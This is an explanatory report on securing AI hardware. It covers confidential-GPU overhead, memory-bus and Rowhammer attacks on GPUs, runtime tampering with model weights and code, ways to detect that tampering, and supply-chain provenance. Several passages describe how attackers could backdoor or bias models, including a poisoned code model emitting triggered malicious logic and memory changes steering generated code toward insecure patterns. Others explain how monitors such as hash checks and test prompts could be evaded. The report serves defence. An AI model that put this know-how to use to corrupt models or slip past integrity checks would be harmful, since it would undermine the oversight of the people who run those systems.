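NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a confidential mode since 2023. They work with either AMD's protection on the host processor, which Gu and colleagues used, or Intel's, which Asad and Grunseid used. By 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI, according to Unmitigated Risk. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that Google Cloud offers confidential H100s on only one type of machine, which has an Intel processor and a single GPU, so models too large for one H100 do not fit.

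Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym tested that machine with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid made the same comparison on a server with Blackwell B200 GPUs.

| Hardware | Job | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, Google Cloud | Running Mistral-7B | 15% fewer tokens per second | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, Google Cloud | Running Qwen3-30B | 17% fewer | Wang and colleagues |
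| One B200, standard software | Running Qwen3-8B | 34–39% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Running Qwen2.5-72B | about 1% fewer, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, modified software | Running MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | Running MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 11–13% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |

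Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the lower speed. The table shows the difference as a share of the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do.

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates about as fast as before, but communication is slower. On a single GPU, much of the delay comes from handing over work in small pieces. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU gives the GPU a task. vLLM, a popular program for running models, hands over about 185 tasks each time it generates the next token for a batch of users. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 milliseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured. Bundling the tasks removes most of the delay. In a simplified test with 181 tasks per step, confidential mode made each step 141% longer when the CPU sent the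 tasks one by one and 4% longer when it sent them as a single bundle.

The loss of 34–39% had another software cause. SGLang, the program in that test, normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss, but the standard versions of these programs did not yet include the change.

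The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads a prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14% of its speed when it produced 256 tokens per answer and 1% when it produced 2,048. In training, the GPUs exchange data throughout, so the slowdown persists. An overhead of 13% would add about eight days to a 60-day training run. With FP8, a more compact number format, encryption made each training step take 24% longer.

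Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, although they published the high ones too. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of their slowdown, so their results don't show how much of the lost performance better software could recover on an H100. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. The larger model also reached its limit earlier in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, which a company would miss if it tested only under light load. They ran their tests with Secure Boot off, so they measured the slowdown on a system that was not fully locked down.

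The overhead of confidential computing is probably low enough for running models that it no longer determines whether to use it, provided someone tunes the software. There is no comparable evidence for training across many servers.

### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on the processors that confidential computing depends on. Each attack involves attaching a small device to the server's memory. The attacks work because server processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same text, so an observer can recognise repeats and learn from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect a terabyte on servers, Intel accepted the weakness and also gave up the checks that detect altered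 or replayed memory.

The cheapest attack was Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Their device cost less than €50 and defeated both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says that it leaves no trace, and that an attacker might get access to the board through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. The attack only observes memory, but that was enough to extract the key an Intel server uses to sign its SGX attestation reports. It costs under $1,000 using second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

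Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October the Georgia Tech and Purdue group extended WireTap to DDR5, the current type, and called the result TEE.fail. Its equipment also costs less than $1,000, though earlier researchers had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a data-centre owner has.

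TEE.fail broke the guarantees of both SGX and TDX on Intel servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated machine that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy, which they could use to sign false reports for any computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted secret keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop similar earlier attacks.

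Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could also present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran unprotected AI workloads that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

### "Out of scope"

Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities because it had stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited protection against attackers with physical access. It added that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the October attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP was not designed to withstand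 physical attacks.

AMD does sometimes mitigate attacks that need physical access. In December 2025 it released mitigations for another such attack, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls them an extra layer of defence. That attack targeted firmware, which AMD can update, but the memory encryption is part of the processor's hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change it.

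The reply is fair as a statement about the product, because the makers published the limits in advance. Many customers are also worried about other threats. These attacks change little for a hospital that fears other tenants, a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the building.

Attestation does not protect a tenant from a data centre owner who tampers with the hardware. The owner can open any server, already controls the operating system, and can easily afford the $1,000 for an attack, while the tenant still sees a valid report. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to cover (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

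A forged report can also harm tenants whose own data centre operator is honest. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key and use it to impersonate a server in a reputable data centre. A valid Intel or AMD certificate is therefore not enough, and customers also need to check which machine signed the report. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues describe lists of approved processors and proofs that a machine is in a known data centre, which some blockchain services have begun to adopt. These measures establish who physically controls the hardware, but tenants must still trust that party.

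Confidential computing still helps such a tenant, because fewer employees could steal its data and theft would take more work. But the tenant should not rely on attestation alone to protect data it would not entrust to the data centre's owner.

### Dependence on the host processor

NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a trusted environment on the host processor. The virtual machine holds the customer's code and data before they reach the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who gets into the virtual machine therefore also controls the GPU's work, even if the GPU has no flaw.

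Some attacks on the host processor need only software, not physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud operator could use it to read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and to forge their attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to concern the same flaw, lists firmware fixes for the affected processors. Unlike the memory attacks, this one has a fix, but each customer has to make sure that its attestation policy requires it.

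Other attacks infer information about a program without breaking the encryption. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research where the host traced which parts of memory Intel's confidential virtual machines used. These memory access patterns can reveal what a program is doing if its behaviour depends on secret data. AMD regards these techniques as known and outside its threat model, and advises developers to write sensitive code so that its timing does not depend on secrets. That advice is reasonable for a short encryption routine but much harder to follow for a large AI program.

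### What a valid report leaves out

A matching hash shows that the server loaded the code the customer approved, but that code may still be insecure. Suppose the hospital approves a program that is misconfigured and writes patients' questions to an unencrypted log. The measurements still match, so the verifier releases the key, and the operator can read the patients' questions in the log.

Customers could in principle inspect all the code before approving it, but AI software is large and changes often. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists checking workload code as an open research problem even when the system software beneath it is trustworthy, because a developer may have disguised what the code does.

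The measurements also cover the code only as it was when it loaded. If an intruder later uses a memory error to change the running program, as in the network-boot attack of October 2026, the register still holds the hash of the original. Requesting a new report with a new random number does not reveal the change, because the hardware signs the same measurements again.

Confidential computing can even make such changes harder to notice. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off detailed GPU profiling because an operator could use it to spy on the customer, but an honest operator might have used the same profiling to detect a problem.

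### Ascend-CC, a design that does not trust the host

An alternative is to build the protection into the accelerator itself. Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built Ascend-CC (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a system in which the customer trusts only the accelerator, in this case Huawei's Ascend 910A. The host processor handles only encrypted files.

The design assumes that the model owner and the data owner do not trust each other either. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware version to both owners, then agrees on a separate secret key with each. The owners encrypt the model and the data with these keys, and the host copies both into the accelerator's memory. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator removes the host's access to that part of its memory before decrypting anything. After the calculation, it encrypts the result with the data owner's key before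 the host can collect it.

Even with the memory locked, a malicious host could steal the model's weights, because the host also supplies the list of tasks the accelerator performs. To multiply two tables of numbers, for instance, the host would tell the accelerator to copy the tables in, multiply them and copy the answer out. A malicious host could add a task that copies the weights into the answer. Ascend-CC therefore has the model's owner produce an authentication code for the correct sequence of programs. With the data owner's help, the accelerator checks the tasks against this code and stops if anything differs. Dhar and colleagues call this task attestation. It also covers the order in which the host makes code run, whereas an ordinary attestation report covers only the code a device has loaded.

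The measured slowdown was generally less than 0.1% for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. A model with 125 million weights took 16% longer on very short inputs and 0.91% longer on inputs of about 2,000 tokens.

With this design, an attack on the host's memory like TEE.fail should yield only encrypted data. A stolen Intel or AMD key would be useless because the accelerator's identity does not depend on either company. For these reasons, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as a promising direction.

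The evidence for this approach is still thin. Dhar and colleagues give only an informal argument for its security and exclude attacks that exploit timing or other indirect signals. They tested single accelerators with 32 gigabytes of memory, one request at a time, whereas the largest current models need many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Task attestation also cannot show whether the approved programs are free of flaws.

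Ascend-CC required changes only to the accelerator's firmware and supporting software, not new hardware. But a well-protected accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so customers who want this design on another company's chips have to persuade that company to build it.

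## Tampering with a model while it runs, and how to detect it

Verifying a model file's signature and attesting the server that loads it will not detect changes made to the model after loading. The weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the model is in service, and the chip reads them again for every token it generates. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that the weights are unencrypted at that point because the calculations need direct access to their values.

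The driver, the accelerator's firmware and the network cards can also reach the memory that holds the weights. An intruder who controls any of these may be able to change a weight without changing the file on disk, so rechecking the file would not detect the tampering. Confidential mode blocks some of these routes, but only for customers who turn it on, and it still gives the customer's own virtual machine full control of the GPU.

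### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026 Eclypsium published a report on the demonstration with NVIDIA that Garland describes, in which compromising the infrastructure affected a model's reasoning. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, because the model depends on its operating system and graphics drivers. Attackers can also get in through memory controllers, management processors and attached devices.

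Eclypsium says a small change in memory could bias a model that writes software towards weaker checks of security certificates, an unsafe software package, or a particular insecure coding pattern. The programs it wrote would probably still run, so a programmer might not notice for a long time. Eclypsium describes these as possible attacks and doesn't give a measured success rate for them.

Traditional security controls did not detect the compromise because they mostly check for malicious files, suspicious processes and unusual network connections, rather than changed numbers in accelerator memory.

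Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells a platform that checks GPUs, management controllers and network devices in AI data centres (Eclypsium, *AI Infrastructure*), and it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Academic researchers had already measured a different way of altering a running model, and their results do not depend on Eclypsium's.

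### A tenant who escapes from a container

If an operator rents out parts of a server, an attacker can get access by becoming a customer. Containers are supposed to keep customers away from everyone else's models.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit is the software that gives containers access to a server's GPUs. In July 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. While setting up a container, the toolkit ran a program with administrator rights on the host, and that program accepted settings from the container. A malicious customer could therefore run their own code on the host as administrator, then read or change the models and data of other customers on the same server.

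NVIDIA released a corrected version. The mistake was in a privileged helper program, not in the GPU or the models. Because all the containers on a server share one operating system, that single mistake removed the separation between them. Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. If each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container must still escape the virtual machine.

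### GPUHammer and the damage one bit can do

Some attacks on memory need no software flaw. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge and arrange the bits in rows. Repeatedly opening one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and if enough leaks before the chip next refreshes those rows, bits flip between 0 and 1. This effect, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Attackers only have to access their own data, so rules about where each program may write do not stop the attack.

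In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The memory chips have a defence that tracks up to 16 frequently accessed rows in each bank, or section of memory, and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. The researchers overwhelmed this defence by spreading their accesses over more than 16 rows. They could flip eight bits across the four banks they tested.

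The position of the flipped bits matters more than their number, which is only eight in 48 gigabytes. In the 16-bit format FP16, a weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent that sets its scale, and ten for its digits. The number 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so −7 becomes 8, or 01000 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11000, which is 24. Subtracting 15 leaves 9, so the flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, to 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655.

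A weight that large overwhelms the others in its part of the model. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

That figure is the worst of 50 attempts, in which Lin and colleagues moved the model around in memory so that the faulty bit landed on different weights. But across five models, the average loss passed 99% of the original accuracy after only eight attempts. Two of the four flips they tried hit a weight's mantissa and had almost no effect. None of their flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. The attacker and the victim also had to share the card, with error correction switched off.

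### GPUBreach and control of the whole memory

GPUHammer could ruin a model, but the attacker had little control over how the model changed. Three attacks disclosed by early April 2026 went further by targeting the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data are in physical memory. A flipped bit in the attacker's own page table can give the attacker's program access to that table. The program can then rewrite the entries to reach everything in GPU memory.

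Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards in *GDDRHammer* and found nearly all the RTX A6000s vulnerable, so the first result was not due to one faulty card. Their attack averaged 129 bit flips per bank, compared with two in the GPUHammer experiments. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the GeForge attack produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

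Both attacks could also spread from the GPU to the host processor's memory, but only if the machine's IOMMU was switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory an attached device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that it is off by default in BIOS settings.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. It exploited the small area of host memory where a GPU must be able to write messages for its driver. The researchers found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used data from the GPU without checking it. By corrupting a message to the driver, an ordinary user's program could gain administrator rights over the whole machine.

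In one experiment, changing a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs matrix arithmetic for many AI programs, reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the tampering.

Lin and colleagues call this tampering stealthy, which is fair in the sense that a memory check would miss it, but a classifier that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 would soon be noticed. It would be more serious if an attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory made a small, targeted change of the kind Eclypsium describes. The GPUBreach experiments did not include such a change, but they showed that the same access exposes secrets. The researchers read a language model's weights out of memory and recovered a short-lived encryption key in 44 of 1,000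 attempts.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

NVIDIA's main advice against these attacks was to turn on error correction, which stores extra check bits beside the data. In a simplified version, the memory keeps four copies of every bit, so 0 is stored as 0000. If one copy flips, leaving 0100, the memory restores 0000 by majority. Two flips leave 0110, a tie, so the memory can report an error but cannot repair it. Three flips leave 0111, which is also what 1111 becomes after one flip. The memory therefore changes the remaining 0 to 1, records a routine repair and returns the wrong value.

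NVIDIA has not published its real error-correction scheme. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) infers from the A6000's behaviour that the scheme uses 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data. Like the toy version, it corrects one flipped bit, detects two and can misread three.

Three flips so close together used to be very unlikely. GPUThor made them more likely by accessing the rows next to its target far more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's defence. With error correction off, it flipped 57,247 different bits in four banks of an A6000, where the GPUHammer method flipped 22.

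The researchers then switched on error correction and attacked four banks for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it failed to recognise, in which three bits had flipped and the correction flipped a fourth.

Even a detected error does damage, because the card stops every program and needs a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud server with roughly one such error an hour would lose about five and a half hours a day. The card also keeps working for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects the error, which was long enough for the researchers to take over the host when the IOMMU was off. The undetected error let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

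Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The attacker was the only one using the card, so the experiment shows how an ordinary user can become administrator of a machine with error correction on. It does not show that one tenant can change another's model under the same conditions.

### Which memory the researchers tested

| Memory | Products | Bits flipped? | Reported by |
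|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060 | Yes | Tom's Hardware |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 laptop version, A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | No | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| GDDR7 | Newer cards | No | Tom's Hardware |
| HBM2 | A30 | No | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
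| HBM2e | A100 | No | Lin and colleagues, GPUHammer |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100 and later data-centre accelerators | Not tested | |

All the successful attacks were on GDDR6, which is common in workstations and cheaper cloud servers. The largest models run mainly on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The evidence therefore does not show that Rowhammer threatens large AI clusters today.

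It does not show that such a cluster is safe either. Earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chip, but that too can fail when several bits flip together. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because a better one may follow. On the A4500, the GPUHammer method produced 19 bit flips and GPUThor produced 18,756. The GPUBreach paper (Lin et al.) points out that NVIDIA's own security notice lists several generations of its GPUs, up to Blackwell, as possibly affected.

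### Error correction and device isolation as defences

Error correction is still worth turning on. It stopped every earlier Rowhammer attack on GPUs, and it made the next one take days instead of minutes. On the A6000, it slows AI programs by 3–10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. Some operators evidently think that is too much, since GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out cards with error correction off by default.

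Error-correcting memory does not protect against an intruder who controls the driver. When the driver writes a false weight, the hardware calculates matching check bits because it cannot distinguish a malicious write from a legitimate one.

Operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may indicate a Rowhammer attack. However, in the GPUThor tests, the cards' error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an undetected triple bit flip does not cause the card to replace the faulty row. Lasting fixes have to come from memory makers, such as counting how often each row opens and refreshing its neighbours before their bits flip, or protecting page tables with a cryptographic code that an attacker cannot forge.

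Device isolation limits how far an attack can spread. Turning on the IOMMU blocks the GPU's direct access to the rest of the host's memory, although an attacker could still get through by finding a driver that accepts the GPU's messages without checking them. The IOMMU does not protect a model that is already in the GPU's memory.

The operator can keep other customers off the GPU or give each one a separate part of its memory. The GPUHammer paper argues that confidential computing and Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, each defeat its attack because they keep the attacker's data out of the victim's memory banks. That separation may not stop the GPUBreach attack, which starts by corrupting the attacker's own page table. The GPUBreach paper lists whether the attack works under either protection as unknown. An AI company that runs only its own code on its own accelerators avoids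 much of the problem if none of that code is malicious.

### Hashing the weights while the model runs

These defences try to prevent tampering, but an operator can also look for its effects. The simplest way is to hash the weights when they are loaded and again at intervals. The weights should not change while the model is in service, so any difference between the hashes is a sign of a fault or an attack.

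Checking a hash of the weights every few minutes should take little of the machine's time. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights spread over eight accelerators, each accelerator holds 125 gigabytes. At 3 terabytes a second, it can read them in about 0.04 seconds, though calculating the hash adds to this.

A periodic check can miss a temporary change. If the operator checks every ten minutes and an attacker alters the weights for one minute at a random time, the chance of detecting the change is about 10%. Periodic hash checks also do not suit training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

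GPUBreach exposes a bigger gap because it altered the code without changing the weights. Hashing the code as well would help, but users normally cannot inspect the code in an NVIDIA GPU's memory. An attacker who controls the page tables might also direct the checking program to an unaltered copy of the weights while the model uses the altered ones.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives the running model a question for which the operator has already recorded the correct output. It checks the weights, code and chip together, so the operator doesn't need to know which of them might be at fault. A model under either of the Toronto group's accuracy attacks would fail the test almost at once.

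A targeted change is much harder to catch. If it affects one prompt in 10,000, a hundred random test questions have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, and the operator would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Questions about likely targets, such as certificate checks, improve the odds. The operator should change the questions often and make them look like ordinary requests, because an attacker who can recognise a test can let the model answer it normally.

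The same model can produce slightly different numbers depending on how many requests the server is handling at once, because the load can change the order of additions, which affects rounding. A tampering check that requires an exact match can therefore cause false alarms unless the operator keeps the test conditions constant.

### Redundant computation

Instead of preparing questions, an operator can send some real requests to a second server and compare the answers. Repeating 1% of requests adds about 1% to the cost. Each altered answer then has a 1% chance of being checked, so the chance of catching at least one out of 100 is 63%. The comparison fails if both servers have the same compromised firmware, which is quite possible in a cluster of identical machines. Using accelerators from another maker reduces that risk but makes rounding differences more common.

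Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, can be checked with less computation. The check is based on a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s. For example, in a tiny layer whose weights are 5 and 6 in the first row and 7 and 8 in the second, the input (1, 2) gives a first output of 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and a second output of 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22.

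When the model loads and its weights are known to be correct, the checker picks two secret random numbers, say 3 and 1. It uses them to combine each row of weights into one number, giving 5 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 21 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 29, and stores the results. When the model runs, the checker multiplies the inputs by these stored numbers and adds the products, giving 1 × 21 + 2 × 29 = 79. It then combines the outputs with the secret numbers and gets the same result, 19 × 3 + 22 × 1 = 79.

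If an attacker changes the weight 8 to 9, the second output becomes 24 and the last sum becomes 81. Altered code that produced the same wrong output would also fail the check, so it covers both GPUHammer's target and GPUBreach's. An attacker could evade the check by raising the first output by 1 and lowering the second by 3, but would have to know or guess the secret numbers to choose those changes. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the multiplication takes 100 million steps and the check takes about 20,000.

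Rounding is again a difficulty because the checker has to tolerate small discrepancies, so a small enough change could go undetected. The check also covers only the multiplications, so an attacker could alter the steps between them or replace the final answer. The checker has to run somewhere the attacker cannot reach, such as a confidential virtual machine on the host. The GPU would then have to send the checker the inputs and outputs of every layer being checked, over the connection that confidential mode already slows down.

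## Traceable hardware: identity, custody and inspection from factory to rack

Checks on a running model depend on its chips being the ones their maker designed. A counterfeit accelerator may fail early, and an accelerator with a hidden circuit could leak data while passing every software test. Buyers therefore want to know where each chip came from and who has handled it since.

### From design to disposal

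To design an accelerator, engineers write code that describes its circuits in a hardware language, buy ready-made blocks from other firms, and use software to turn the result into a layout, a map of where every component goes. A dishonest employee or supplier could add a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, at this stage. Language models can now write some of this code, and *RTLGuard* (2026) describes how a poisoned model could produce malicious logic whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger.

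The foundry, usually TSMC, then makes the chip from the layout, and someone there could add or replace circuits. A packaging plant mounts the chip beside its memory. Someone there could substitute inferior memory or sell an old chip under new markings. The board manufacturer adds power regulators, flash memory and other parts from many suppliers, and any of these parts could be counterfeit or contain altered firmware.

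During shipping, a thief can swap genuine parts for fakes, and an intelligence service can open a crate, alter a board and reseal it. Technicians who install the server have similar opportunities.

Old accelerators can return to the market after disposal. Notebookcheck reports that heavily used H100s and A100s typically last two to five years, and that one repair specialist set up a subsidiary in late 2024 to refurbish AI GPUs. A refurbished card may have replacement memory, and it may carry firmware from an unknown previous owner.

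### A key inside the chip

A serial-number sticker is poor proof of a server's identity. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they staged thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a government inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. No court had ruled on these allegations when prosecutors announced them.

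A replica without a working chip could not pass attestation, because it would have no secret key to sign with. Gu and colleagues describe how only one security processor inside the H100 GPU can read the factory-installed key. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an accelerator that derives separate keys for the card and the platform. The platform key's certificate also records firmware hashes, which helps a buyer tell changed firmware from a changed card.

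The key has to be secret from the start. If factory equipment generates it and sends it to the chip, anyone who controls that equipment can keep a copy and make a clone. A chip that generates its own key and releases only the public half avoids this problem, but the factory must still certify only keys from genuine chips. A later owner might also extract the key. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a think-tank paper, warns that makers of commercial chips do not typically design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

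Even a perfectly protected key identifies only the chip, not the card it is mounted on. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer of second-hand H100 cards asked why their electronic identifier belonged to a different version of the product. The reply explained that attestation could show, to a degree of certainty, that the chip was a real H100, but that it would still succeed if someone had moved the chip to a different type of board and got it working there.

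### Parts lists and custody records

A platform certificate covers the rest of the server. It lists the main components, with their makers, models and serial numbers, and the manufacturer signs it at the factory. It also identifies the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own key, so an attacker who copies the certificate to another server still lacks the right TPM.

A hardware bill of materials can list the individual parts on a board and where they came from. Intel's Transparent Supply Chain service produces a similar file with part, batch and lot numbers and sourcing information. If a supplier discovers a bad batch of power regulators, the operator can use such a file to find the affected servers. The file alone does not prove that the machine contains the listed parts.

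Custody records show who held a shipment, when they handed it over, and which numbered seals were on the crate. A buyer can use them to decide what to inspect more closely, for example if a two-day journey took nine days or a seal number changed on the way. But the people who write these records can falsify them. The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and executives of a Southeast Asian company prepared false documents that named the company as the servers' final user.

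### How a buyer checks a delivered server

NIST has tried out these tools with manufacturers. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, set out four steps for a buyer:

1. Obtain the platform certificate from the server or the manufacturer's website.
2. Check that its signature leads back to the manufacturer.
3. Scan the server and compare its components with the signed list.
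4. Enter the server in the company's inventory under a unique identifier.

They recommend keeping the server isolated from the company's network until it passes.

On a Dell server, the certificate is stored in the BMC. Dell's tool checks the signature and then challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the matching private key. If either check fails, the tool stops before using the parts list. Otherwise it scans the server and reports any listed component that someone has removed or swapped. The check needs no network connection, so a data centre can run it before connecting the server to a network.

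Diamond and colleagues also tested whether the tools would detect a mismatch. Intel's software rejected the component file for a different computer, and then rejected the wrong platform certificate. In another test, they changed a virtual machine's virtual hardware, and the monitoring system detected it.

These results are encouraging but limited. A fake part that reports the serial number of the part it replaced is harder to detect than a mismatched file. The researchers describe their work as neither a comprehensive test nor a simulated attack, and some of the tools were prototypes. The test hardware included servers from Dell, HPE and Intel, but no AI accelerators.

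Seagate's hard drives offer stronger protection against a copied serial number because each drive has its own key and can attest to its identity and firmware. A buyer of an AI server could likewise compare each GPU's signed identity with the factory list, but simple parts such as power regulators generally cannot sign anything.

A legitimate repair that replaces a part also makes the server differ from its factory list. The owner can issue a "delta" certificate, which records the change and refers back to the original. Dell's technicians instead generate a new list, which Dell signs. In a cluster where parts fail every day, many people may need to request these updates, and anyone who can get one signed can make a malicious swap look like a repair.

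### Documented counterfeits

The best-documented fakes are consumer graphics cards, not data-centre accelerators. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* describes a customer who paid about $1,392 for each card. Three contained older chips, which the technician recognised partly from the position of a QR code. TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam* reports that someone had polished the markings off an older chip and laser-engraved new ones. The older chip fitted the same connections and was nearly the same size, at 628 square millimetres compared with 608 for the genuine one.

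Counterfeits vary greatly in quality. Heise's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a fake so well made that the technician who examined it believed only a graphics-card factory could have produced it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports on a broken RTX 4090, bought for about $222, that contained a piece of plastic made to look like the silicon chip.

Fake minor components may be a bigger problem for data centres, because manufacturers can unknowingly build them into genuine products. Tom's Hardware reports that a chip-relabelling ring in Shenzhen allegedly sold to other suppliers, not directly to consumers. It also reports a separate case in which US prosecutors said smugglers had relabelled genuine H100 and H200 accelerators with a fictional brand.

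ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic parts, recorded 748 in 2025, down 29.1% from the year before. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists Supermicro among the brands reported for the first time, and suggests that high-end AI components are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated. The low count is weak evidence of safety because companies report voluntarily, and the makers of components and finished equipment together supplied only about 5% of the reports.

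Counterfeiters usually want money, and their products fall short of their specifications. A chip containing a hardware Trojan could meet its specifications while also performing malicious functions. A performance test may therefore expose a counterfeit but miss a Trojan.

### What inspection can find

Electrical tests send signals through a part and compare its responses with the specification. They are quick and leave the part intact, but even ordinary counterfeits often pass. Akhoundov found that 24% of suspected counterfeits had passed electrical tests and 12% had failed, so two-thirds of those with a recorded result had passed. The true share may be higher, because companies often don't report passes.

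A hidden circuit is even harder to find this way. If it activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a machine that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

An inspector can X-ray a package without opening it and compare the size of the chip, the wiring and the number of components with those of a known good unit. This can reveal a missing or extra chip on a board, but ordinary X-ray equipment cannot distinguish the individual transistors in a modern processor.

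To check that a chip's circuits match its design, a laboratory has to destroy the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues removed the silicon from the backs of four chips and photographed the circuits with an electron microscope. They compared the images with the design files, which other team members had secretly changed to differ from the chips in 40 places. The files covered 3.4 million logic cells, the small building blocks of a circuit.

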